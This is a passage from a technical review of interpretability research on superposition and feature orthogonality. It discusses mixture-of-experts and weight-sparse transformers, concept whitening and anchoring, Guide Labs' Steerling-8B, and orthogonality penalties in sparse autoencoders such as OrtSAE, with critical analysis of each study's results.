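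### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router picks which blocks of neurons, called experts, to run on each input. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction on toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total.

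| Network | Dimensions in total | Dimensions used on one input |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (dense) | 20 | 20 |
| 4 experts, 1 active | 20 | 5 |
| 10 experts, 2 active | 20 | 4 |
| 20 experts, 5 active | 20 | 5 |

The dense network represented the most features per dimension. This number fell to nearly one as the experts became smaller and more numerous. Within the experts, a feature can interfere only with other features in the same expert, so it competes for dimensions only with those.

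The paper's results are less favourable than its abstract, which suggests that this approach could make models more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". The dense network had a lower loss at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the dense network's advantage to superposition.

Two aspects of the design make the mixtures' extra loss hard to interpret. The mixtures used at most a quarter of their dimensions on any input, so they did less computation inside the experts than the dense network, which may account for some of the extra loss. On the other hand, the count of 20 dimensions leaves out the router, which receives all 100 features before any compression. With 20 experts, the router has 2,000 weights, as many as the dense network's table of feature directions. These uncounted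 weights may partly explain why the gap narrowed.

Chaudhari and colleagues also ran smaller experiments, with two or three features, in which they fixed the number of active dimensions. Each new expert then increased the total width, and the average loss fell as they added experts. So the mixtures did worse than a dense network with the same total width, but better than one with the same active width.

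In principle, a mixture-of-experts model with enough experts could avoid superposition entirely. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a design with a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features, of which at most five are active, it would need about 75 million experts with five dimensions each. Real models have far fewer experts, which would still have to share dimensions among features.

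### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI measured the trade-off between capability and interpretability in language models. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Most of the models had eight layers and a width of 2,048.

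Gao and colleagues measured legibility by the size of circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that can perform a task by itself, and its size is the number of nonzero weights that connect its parts. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of accuracy when the activations of everything else were replaced with their averages. They also tried disabling only the circuit, which badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

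At the same overall loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. The circuit for quotation marks needed only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another identifies its type. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type to the end of the string.

This level of detail let the researchers predict a mistake. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute that average, and long lists did make the model close nested lists incorrectly. They also caused this mistake in dense models of similar ability.

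The cost again depends on what stays fixed:

- With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but raised the loss.
- With the number of nonzero weights fixed, making the model wider lowered the loss and also made circuits smaller.
- At equal capability, sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones, both to train and to run.

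Some of that computation comes from inefficient hardware use and training rather than from separating features. Graphics chips have special circuits for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, but these circuits can't process scattered weights efficiently. On the H100, a widely used chip, they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also left many neurons permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues expect improvements, but they think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

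Sparse weights do not guarantee orthogonal features. Suppose each neuron writes to four of 2,048 dimensions, chosen at random, with weights of equal size and random sign. More than 99% of pairs of neurons then share no dimension, so their output vectors are exactly orthogonal. But a pair that shares one dimension has an overlap of 1/4, more than ten times the typical overlap of dense random vectors. The average squared overlap is 1/2,048 for both sparse and dense vectors. Sparsity therefore replaces many tiny overlaps with a few large ones, which are much easier to trace. Gao and colleagues also found some sharing in the trained models, where concepts were spread over several neurons that also had other functions, especially in the harder tasks.

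*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), a follow-up, examined single weights instead of circuits. It covered one of these coding models, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and the dense language model Pythia-70m. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models. This strengthens the evidence that sparse weights make models easier to interpret, but it does not reduce the compute that sparse models need.

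Gao and colleagues also tried to get some of the benefit while keeping a dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change back to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They describe this result as preliminary, and the dense model had only four layers.

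### Robustness to deliberate attacks

A model can have a low average loss and still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead it, usually through a small, carefully chosen change to an ordinary input. An attacker can create them by exploiting the worst-case interference described earlier. Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. They also describe small classifiers by Stevinson and colleagues that became orthogonal once they had as many dimensions as classes. All 1,000 attacks on those classifiers failed, but the improvement came from the extra width.

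Training on adversarial examples can make a network more robust, and it reduced superposition in toy networks. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) investigated the reason using a network with 20 dimensions for 100 features. Half of the training loss came from ordinary inputs and half from adversarial ones. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network represented fewer features than one trained normally.

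Elimadi then made 30 features strong, multiplying their values by 6, and 70 features weak, multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity, while ordinary training removed none at the two highest levels.

The design makes this outcome hard to avoid. At 90% sparsity, the attacks have a total size of nearly 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker can easily erase or fake one. Dropping the weak features would also barely raise the loss on ordinary inputs, which Elimadi does not report. A strong feature has 900 times the mean square value of a weak one, so all 70 weak features together account for less than 0.3% of the total mean square value.

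Adversarial training reduced superposition by making the network store fewer features, but it did not make the remaining features orthogonal. The 30 strong features still outnumbered the 20 dimensions, and the features that remained tended to form opposite pairs.

The effect may not carry over to larger networks. Bereska and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, used SAEs to estimate feature counts and found that adversarial training increased them on simple tasks in networks with spare capacity, but reduced them when the task was hard or the network was small. SAE-based counts are uncertain, but this pattern would make sense if robust networks drop features only when they lack capacity.

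### No direct test on a language model

None of these experiments compared the same language model, at equal width, trained with and without an orthogonality constraint. Liu and colleagues made the equal-width comparison only in toy networks. Gao and colleagues trained real language models but constrained weights instead of angles. Miller and colleagues came closer by penalising overlap in a language model, but they did so during fine-tuning, after the model had already learned its features.

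Because a language model's feature directions are unknown, designers would have to constrain something else, such as the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. LFM2.5-350M has 4.5 neurons per dimension in each block, so making all of a block's output vectors orthogonal would require removing more than three quarters of its neurons. The smaller model would have fewer parameters and use less computation, and its loss would probably rise for those reasons alone. Making the residual stream 4.5 times wider would leave room for every neuron in a block, but the models being compared would then differ in width.

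## Reserving directions for named concepts

To monitor or delete ten particular concepts, it may be enough to give them known directions during training, keep other features away from those directions, and let everything else in the layer overlap. Researchers first assigned directions to named concepts in image classifiers, and a company has since built a language model around more than 30,000 named concepts.

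### One concept per axis

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced one normalisation layer of an image classifier with a module that works in two steps. The first step whitens the activations, so that their coordinates are uncorrelated. Whitened activations stay white under any rotation, so the second step is free to pick the rotation that suits the concepts. It looks for orthogonal axes q₁, …, q_d that maximise

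Σⱼ (average of qⱼ·h over example images of concept j)

where h is the whitened activation vector and the sum runs over the named concepts. Each named concept gets its own axis, and the leftover axes have no assigned meaning.

Chen and colleagues put the module into four already trained classifiers, which identified scenes such as airfields and bedrooms. They then trained each classifier for one more pass through the data, with three concepts at a time. The concepts were objects such as "airplane" and "bed", and their example images came from a separate dataset.

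| Classifier | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Going from three concepts to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But a layer with d axes can hold at most d concepts, and the deepest layer modified in ResNet18 has 512 axes, so nine concepts used less than 2% of them. Whitening followed by a rotation is also an invertible linear map, so it discards no information by itself.

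The leftover axes can also hold features in superposition. For example, five independent features of equal variance could have directions that form the pentagon from the toy network. Their activations have the same variance in every direction, so whitening rescales them without changing the angles between them. A rotation can then align one feature with the first axis, but that axis still responds to the two neighbouring features with weight 0.31 each and to the other two with weight −0.81 each. Concept whitening therefore makes the named axes orthogonal to each other but does not remove unnamed features from them.

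The module made the named concepts easier to read. With seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was 0.05, compared with 0.74 in an ordinary network. Also training the ordinary network to classify the concepts left the figure at about 0.74, so classifying concepts well does not by itself make them orthogonal. In the deepest layer tested, the "airplane" axis ranked a random airplane image above a random image of another object 99% of the time. In the second layer, it did so only 82% of the time, and the images that activated it most showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. An axis is labelled with the concept its designers wanted it to represent, but an early layer may be unable to compute that concept.

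Related concepts are harder to align with orthogonal axes. Suppose typical images of "airplane" and "sky" still point 60 degrees apart after whitening. In the best pair of orthogonal axes, each axis is 15 degrees from its concept, so an image of plain sky has a value of 0.26 on the airplane axis. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strong for such pairs. They suggest giving each group of related concepts its own block of axes and allowing correlation within the block.

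### Anchoring a few concepts

Fraser and Wielopolski's Sparse Concept Anchoring fixes the positions of a few concepts in a layer and lets training determine the rest. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary of their work, explains the motive with the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers might find and delete features for the bridge in a trained model, but they could not be sure they had found them all. If training puts the concept in a known place from the start, they don't have to search for it.

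The method scales every activation vector to length one. It then adds penalties to the training loss, where z is the scaled vector, z′ is the vector for another input in the same batch, and v is the direction reserved for the concept:

| Term | Penalty | Inputs it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 − z·v | Those labelled with the concept |
| Subspace | Sum of zᵢ² over dimensions outside the concept's own | Those labelled with the concept |
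| Repulsion from a direction | z·v if positive, otherwise 0 | All |
| Repulsion from a subspace | Sum of zᵢ² over the reserved dimensions | All |
| Separation | Average of (z·z′)¹⁰⁰ over pairs | All |

The anchor term pulls labelled examples towards a single direction. The subspace term suits concepts that need more than one dimension, because it only confines them to a chosen set of dimensions. The repulsion terms push every input away from a reserved area, and the anchor term then pulls the labelled ones back in.

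The exponent of 100 makes the separation term a loose limit on coherence. A pair of vectors with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The contribution rises to 0.006 at 0.95, 0.37 at 0.99 and 1 for identical vectors. Vectors can therefore overlap with almost no penalty until they are within about 15 degrees of each other. With an exponent of 2, a similarity of 0.9 would have contributed 0.81, and training would have pushed the vectors towards right angles. However, the term compares the activations of whole inputs, so it stops different inputs from collapsing onto one point but doesn't limit the overlap between feature directions.

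### Deleting red

Fraser and Wielopolski tested the method on autoencoders that compress and reconstruct colours, each represented by three numbers for red, green and blue. They trained 60 networks per setting from different random starting points and anchored "red" to the first dimension. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training samples had the label "red", or about 0.09%. But the training samples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of only 512 colours, so there was roughly one label for every six distinct colours. Labelling may take more work in a domain where inputs rarely repeat.

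They then removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the component of z along v while the network runs, and it can be switched off. Weight ablation permanently sets all weights into and out of the reserved dimension to zero. The table gives the rise in squared error from zero, averaged over the three colour channels.

| Network | Intervention | Red | Cyan | Five other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
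| Four dimensions, no repulsion | Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Four dimensions, no repulsion | Weight ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Five dimensions, with repulsion | Suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five dimensions, with repulsion | Weight ablation | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Suppression in the first network raised the error on red to 0.284, and ablation in the second raised it to 0.343. Always outputting middle grey for red would give an error of 0.25, and outputting a random colour would give an average error of 1/3. After these interventions, both networks therefore reconstructed red about as poorly as if they had no information about it.

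Ablation damaged cyan in the four-dimensional network because cyan is the opposite of red, and training had placed the two colours at opposite ends of one axis, like the antipodal pairs in the toy network. Deleting that dimension removed both colours, whereas suppression left cyan alone because it acts only on vectors that point towards red.

Repulsion moved cyan off the axis, and the fifth dimension probably mattered too. Colours vary in three independent ways, and so do unit vectors in four dimensions, which lie on the surface of a sphere. Deleting one of the four dimensions leaves only two independent ways to vary, so some different colours must share a point. With five dimensions, the network can lose one and still give every colour its own point.

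The second network also had two hidden layers of 10 units on each side instead of one layer of 16, which raised the number of parameters from about 260 to about 410. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore changed too many things at once to show which change saved cyan.

The results in the table also come from the best runs. For each setting, they narrowed the 60 networks to those that no other network beat on every criterion, then chose the one with the most selective intervention. They measured selectivity using R², based on how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error after the intervention, with 1 being a perfect fit. For suppression, the chosen network scored 0.99 and the average was 0.95. For ablation with repulsion, the chosen network scored 0.98, but the average was 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15. A designer who trained only one network could therefore easily get a much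 less selective deletion. Fraser and Wielopolski's slides give a score of 0.37 for ablation in the four-dimensional network.

The researchers also had to adjust the strength of each penalty by hand during training, after watching how the colours moved, because they found no fixed strengths that worked. Adjusting them this way would be much harder in a layer with thousands of dimensions, which nobody can draw.

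Above all, the experiment does not test superposition. The network stores data with three underlying variables in four or five dimensions, so it can give red its own direction without losing another feature. The near-zero error on the other colours shows that a reserved direction can be deleted with little effect on them when there are spare dimensions.

### The price of ten directions

The Welch bound can be used to estimate how much reserving dimensions increases overlap among the other features in a crowded layer. The table uses the earlier example of 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions. Each reserved concept takes one dimension, and the other features share the rest. The last column applies Vompa's formula to those other features, again with a permitted error of 0.5 and 99% probability.

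| Reserved concepts | Dimensions left | Minimum overlap among the rest | Active features with accurate readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 0.0151 | 31 |
| 10 | 4,086 | 0.0151 | 31 |
| 100 | 3,996 | 0.0153 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 3,096 | 0.0175 | 23 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 0.0217 | 15 |
| 4,000 | 96 | 0.1020 | 0 |

Reserving ten directions raises the minimum overlap by about 0.1%. The increase is small because the layer is wide, and ten dimensions are less than a quarter of a percent of it. In the two-dimensional pentagon, protecting a single feature with SONI eliminated two others. In this layer, the increase becomes serious only when thousands of concepts are protected.

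This calculation covers only storage. Training still has to keep 65,526 other features out of the reserved dimensions, perhaps at every layer, and the penalties used to do this could interfere with learning. A concept such as deception may also need many dimensions, or overlap with others for good reason, as "December" and "Christmas" did. Deleting a concept's reserved direction will not remove the model's ability to use that concept if the model can infer it from the remaining features.

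Fraser's progress report to funders, *concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, describes six preregistered experiments on a transformer that predicts the result of mixing colours. Fraser aimed to anchor a concept such as red throughout the residual stream while matching the accuracy of a model without anchoring, and reports that the method works. But colour mixing involves few concepts, so a model trained on ordinary text would be a much harder test of whether other features stay out of the reserved directions.

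### A language model with more concepts than dimensions

The company Guide Labs took a different approach with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns named concepts throughout its training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its design. Software first labelled about 11 billion passages of text with concepts from a library of 33,732. The model learns to fill in masked tokens, and just before its output it splits the activation vector h into

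h = Σ aᵢKᵢ + Σ bⱼUⱼ + r

Kᵢ is the learned direction of named concept i, and aᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the model detects that concept. The second sum has the same form but covers 101,196 "unknown" concepts that the model finds for itself. The residual r is the part of h that the two sums leave out. Each token's score is an inner product with h, so it splits exactly into one contribution per concept plus one from the residual.

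Steerling-8B has a width of 4,096, which *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study by outside researchers, also reports. The named concepts alone outnumber the dimensions by eight to one, and all the concepts together by 33 to one, so even the named concepts cannot all be mutually orthogonal, and concept whitening could not accommodate them. The unknown concepts are more crowded. To save memory, Guide Labs built the directions for all 101,196 of them from a matrix of rank 256, which confines them to a 256-dimensional subspace. The Welch bound there is 0.062, four times the bound of 0.015 for the named concepts.

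The concepts in this design are still in superposition, because each has its own learned direction but not its own dimension. Madsen and colleagues, however, write that the design "sidesteps superposition by construction" because each concept has its own direction. The design does avoid the need to search for the directions afterwards, since they are parameters of the model. It also records each aᵢ, so nobody has to work out from the sum which concepts went into it.

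The model must still read each aᵢ from h, and interference can cause errors in these readings. In its final form, the model uses up to 32 named and 128 unknown concepts per token. In the earlier example with random directions, Vompa's formula guaranteed accurate readings for up to 31 equally strong features in a layer of this width, and thresholds stopped working reliably at just under 100. Trained directions and unequal strengths may allow more. The reported average cross-entropy for detecting named concepts is 0.002, but this is hard to judge because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any passage, which makes a low average easy to achieve. If a typical passage had ten of them, a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability would score about 0.0027.

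### A penalty that ignores angles

Madsen and colleagues call the representations disentangled, and one of the training losses is meant to keep named and unknown concepts separate. This independence loss penalises covariance between the two sums across tokens. For a single named concept with direction K and a single unknown one with direction U, it is proportional to

cov(a, b)² × ‖K‖² × ‖U‖²

The loss separates the concepts statistically and does not depend on the angle between K and U. It penalizes two concepts that tend to occur together even if their directions are orthogonal, and it does not penalize two concepts with identical directions if their strengths are uncorrelated. No loss in the design separates the named concepts from each other, either statistically or by direction.

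Even the statistical separation was hard to maintain. The independence loss stayed low for most of the main training run, then rose sharply in the final third. Until then, training had often replaced the model's estimates of the concepts with the correct labels. As training relied more on the estimates, the two groups began to carry overlapping information. A further stage of training reduced the loss by 19%. In a smaller test, phasing out the correct labels entirely during the main run lowered the match between concepts and their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Unless constrained, training tends to use a named concept's variable for whatever helps prediction.

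The unknown concepts have no labels, but people can often describe one from the tokens it promotes. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, typing errors and broken text encoding. Most named concepts scored between 0.35 and 0.45 on the company's own measure of coherence, while most unknown ones scored between 0.20 and 0.30.

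### What the concepts cost

Guide Labs says that the concept module worsens performance by a small amount that stays the same as models scale up. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. When they fitted the loss as a power of compute, adding the module changed the exponent from −0.060 to −0.070 for models that predict the next token, and from −0.053 to −0.072 for models like Steerling-8B.

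Taken literally, those exponents imply that models with the module improve faster and eventually overtake the others, rather than suffering a fixed performance penalty. Madsen and colleagues offer a more plausible explanation. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest one but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the improvement look steep. The fits show that the penalty shrinks as models grow, but they don't give a reliable figure for it at 8 billion parameters.

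Comparison with a matching model without concepts would show how much the concept module lowers accuracy, but the full-size comparisons are with other developers' models. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, against 57.8% for six open models of similar size, a relative gap of 11%. The company describes the gap as about 10% and points out that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests, against 45.4% for five comparable models, a relative gap of 26%. Differences in data, compute and training method could account for much of either gap or hide part of the module's effect.

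Madsen and colleagues also trained a smaller model of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without the residual r. Without r, everything the model passes to its output has to come from the listed concepts. Removing it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. The validation loss was also clearly worse throughout. They kept the residual in Steerling-8B because of these results.

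This is a real drawback of forcing a model to be interpretable, because the model could no longer express anything that its two sets of concepts failed to capture. Orthogonality did not cause it, since the concepts overlapped in both versions. In the finished Steerling-8B, concepts account for 88% of the total size of the contributions to output scores. That figure combines named and unknown concepts, so the share from named concepts alone is smaller, but it is unreported.

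### Steering with built-in directions

Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's learned direction to its activations. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested this on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 2 for concept expression and text quality. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

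The later paper compares steering with simply describing the concept in the prompt, using 72 concepts:

| Method | Concept score | Quality score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt, after main training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after further training that included steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly, but the text was much worse. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Building a direction into the model did not guarantee that adding it would work, because the model had not been trained with such additions. Guide Labs then trained it to respond to them, which raised the combined score to roughly that of a prompt.

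Interference complicated suppression. Subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" made publishing words less likely, but it also made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because their output vectors pointed partly the opposite way. Guide Labs fixed this with a ReLU that lowers only the scores of words aligned with the concept. The toy network used the same kind of filter to make overlapping features usable.

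None of these tests measures isolation, because the judge scored only the target concept and the quality of the text. A steering vector that also changed ten related concepts could have received full marks. Accurate internal readings may not be enough to control a model. *Interpretability without actionability*, which used Steerling-8B, concluded that methods based on a model's internals could not correct its errors, even when its representations were almost perfect.

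## Penalising overlap in a sparse autoencoder: OrtSAE

Researchers can also penalise overlap when training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the model. An SAE only describes a model's activations, so the penalty does not change the model's weights, features or capability. The drawback is higher reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE's dictionary fails to reproduce. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) used such a penalty to reduce two common faults in SAE dictionaries.

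### Absorption and composition

Feature absorption happens when a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, an SAE may have a "starts with E" feature that activates on nearly every word beginning with E but not on "elephant". A separate "elephant" feature activates instead and carries the information about the first letter. Anyone who relies on the "starts with E" feature will miss this word, and the gap is hard to notice because the feature works on nearly all the others.

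Feature composition happens when independent features merge. For example, the SAE learns a single direction for "red square" instead of one for "red" and another for "square".

Both faults reduce the number of active directions, which SAE training rewards. Suppose a model represents "starts with E" by a unit vector s and everything else about elephants by an orthogonal unit vector e. A dictionary that contains s and e needs two active directions to reconstruct the activations at "elephant", but a dictionary with s and (s + e)/√2 can do it equally well with one. The combined direction, however, has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with s. A "red square" direction likewise has a similarity of 0.71 with both "red" and "square", even if those two are orthogonal. Korznikov and colleagues therefore expected a penalty on similarity to discourage both faults.

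Standard SAE training has no such penalty. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that two dictionary entries with the same encoder weights always fire together, so the SAE can merge them and use one fewer active entry. But entries with similar decoder directions may fire on different inputs, and nothing in the usual loss pushes those directions apart. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) gives an argument by Till for pushing them apart, which is that a vector can be split into parts in infinitely many ways, so an SAE whose directions are far from orthogonal may settle on the wrong split.

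### The penalty step by step

OrtSAE adds four operations to each training step:

1. Divide the 65,536 dictionary directions at random into eight chunks of 8,192.
2. For each direction, find its largest cosine similarity with any other direction in its chunk.
3. Square these values and average them, first within each chunk and then across chunks.
4. Multiply the result by 0.25 and add it to the usual loss.

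Chunking saves computation because only an eighth of the dictionary's roughly 2.1 billion pairs of directions share a chunk at any step. Any two directions still share a chunk in about 30,000 of the roughly 244,000 training steps. With smaller chunks, a direction's nearest neighbour is less often in the same chunk. Using 64 chunks instead of 4 raised the average similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour from about 0.10 to 0.20.

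The directions cannot all be orthogonal, because the model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, has a width of 2,304 and the dictionary has about 28 directions per dimension. The penalty is a soft limit on coherence. Because it squares each similarity, its gradient is seven times as large at a similarity of 0.7 as at 0.1. At each step it counts only the similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour in the chunk. It also averages over the whole dictionary, so a few very similar pairs can remain while adding little to the penalty.

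The penalty also uses the signed cosine. Two opposite directions have a cosine of −1, which is never the largest among thousands of neighbours, so the penalty does not apply to that pair. An SAE trained this way can keep antipodal pairs like those in the toy network.

### What changed and what it cost

Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of web text. They built OrtSAE on BatchTopK, a standard design that keeps only the largest SAE activations across a batch of inputs, which fixes the average number of active directions per input. They also compared it with Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct Gemma's activations on their own, so that the smallest part learns broad concepts.

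With an average of 70 active directions, OrtSAE's mean nearest-neighbour similarity was 2.7 times lower than BatchTopK's. Absorption was 65% lower and composition 15% lower. The paper also reports 9% more distinct features and a 6% improvement at removing spurious correlations. Explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces, was slightly lower. OrtSAE scored about the same as BatchTopK on how well descriptions predict when a direction fires, on probing for known concepts with a few directions, and on RAVEL, a test of editing one fact without changing others.

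Results from layer 20 of two models, again with 70 active directions, show a similar pattern:

| Model and SAE | Explained variance | Nearest-neighbour similarity | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
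| Llama-3-8B, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

The penalty had very little effect on the language model's loss. At layer 12, replacing the activations with BatchTopK's output raised the loss from 2.4533 to 2.5312, and replacing them with OrtSAE's output raised it to 2.5319, so the penalty made the increase less than 1% larger. Compared with BatchTopK, a version of OrtSAE that computes the penalty only every fifth step took 11% longer to train with eight chunks and 4% longer with 64. *MetaSAEs* (2026), which penalises composite directions more directly, reports a 9.3% rise in reconstruction error on the older model GPT-2 large.

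Near-orthogonality is probably easy to achieve here because random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal. Among 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, each would have a similarity of about 0.09 with its nearest neighbour, not far below OrtSAE's 0.112. SAE training starts from random directions, so the penalty mostly has to keep overlap from building up.

### What the scores measure

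Some of these improvements follow almost automatically from the penalty. To measure composition, Korznikov and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE to rebuild each dictionary direction from about four simpler ones. They judged a dictionary less composite, and so better, when the smaller SAE rebuilt it poorly. This score depends only on the directions, which the penalty changes, and a dictionary of random directions would probably also get a good score.

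The count of distinct features has the same weakness. An OrtSAE direction counted as distinct if its similarity to every direction in a BatchTopK dictionary was below 0.2. By this rule, 9% of OrtSAE's directions were distinct, compared with 1.5% for BatchTopK. But almost every random direction would also pass, because its closest match would have a similarity of only about 0.09. Some of the 9% may be real features that BatchTopK missed, and the penalty may have pushed others into directions the model does not use.

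The absorption score is better evidence because it depends on which directions fire on real words, but the size of its reduction at layer 12 is uncertain. The paper reports a fall of 65%, or 0.17, which implies a drop from about 0.26 to 0.09. The experiment with different numbers of chunks gives absorption rates of 0.15 to 0.20, a drop of roughly 25% to 40%. At layer 20, the reductions were 57% and 53%.

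Reducing overlap may not be the main way to reduce absorption. In both models in the table, the Matryoshka SAE had more overlap than OrtSAE but much less absorption. Training the broad features separately seems to prevent absorption better than pushing all directions apart, although it reduces explained variance more.

OrtSAE's result for spurious correlations is its weakest. The test trains a probe on biased data, for example with only male doctors, then deletes the SAE directions most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored one SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. It found that two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be reliable when the test deletes ten directions, and by 0.086 when it deletes 500. OrtSAE's gain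 over BatchTopK at layer 20 was 0.014 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.048 in Llama-3-8B. On artificial data, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the test.

### Orthogonality between levels of a hierarchy

OrtSAE treats all similar directions alike, but related concepts may have good reason to overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes a looser condition called conditional orthogonality. It assigns each concept to a level of a hierarchy, such as "dog" at one level and "corgi" and "poodle" at the next, and requires

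Dᵢ·Dⱼ = 0 whenever concepts i and j are at different levels

Conditional orthogonality divides a layer into mutually orthogonal subspaces, one for each level of generality. Concepts at the same level may overlap freely. The motivation is Park and colleagues' finding that language models tend to represent "corgi" as the sum of "dog" and an orthogonal vector for the breed. A layer with 2,304 dimensions could use 304 for broad concepts and 2,000 for specific ones, and each subspace could still hold more features than it has dimensions.

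The paper's matching-pursuit SAE encourages this layout through the way it selects directions. At each step, it takes the direction D with the largest inner product with r, the part of the activation vector that remains, and subtracts its contribution:

r′ = r − (D·r)D

Since D has length one, D·r′ = D·r − D·r = 0, so the remainder is orthogonal to the direction just used. The procedure favours orthogonal directions but doesn't guarantee that the next one will be orthogonal to the first. If the first is (1, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1), the SAE might next select (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps the first by 0.6.

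The researchers tested the matching-pursuit SAE on 11 broad artificial concepts, three of which had three children each, for 20 concepts in total. When siblings overlapped only slightly, BatchTopK and a basic SAE confused children with their parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but wrongly gave siblings negative overlaps. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both kinds of structure, though it too failed when siblings overlapped heavily. In vision models, its full dictionaries had more overlap than those of standard SAEs, but the directions it used together on one input had less. Interference comes only from active features, so a dictionary can be easy to read even if many of its directions are similar.

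The advantage may not hold in a larger and more crowded setting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested matching-pursuit SAEs on 16,384 artificial features with hierarchy and correlation. These SAEs reconstructed the activations better than any other design but matched the true features poorly. Reducing the number of dimensions, which increased overlap, improved reconstruction but made the match worse. The SAEs were apparently using accidental overlaps to fit the data.

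### Separating encoders from decoders

An SAE has two vectors for each feature, an encoder direction that detects it and a decoder direction that writes it back. A bi-orthogonality penalty acts on the overlap between one feature's encoder and another's decoder. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, used one in an SAE that attaches a small SAE for specific concepts to each broad concept. For the broad concepts, with encoder directions Eᵢ and decoder directions Dⱼ, the penalty is

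√(sum of (Eᵢ·Dⱼ)² over all i ≠ j) / (m² − m)

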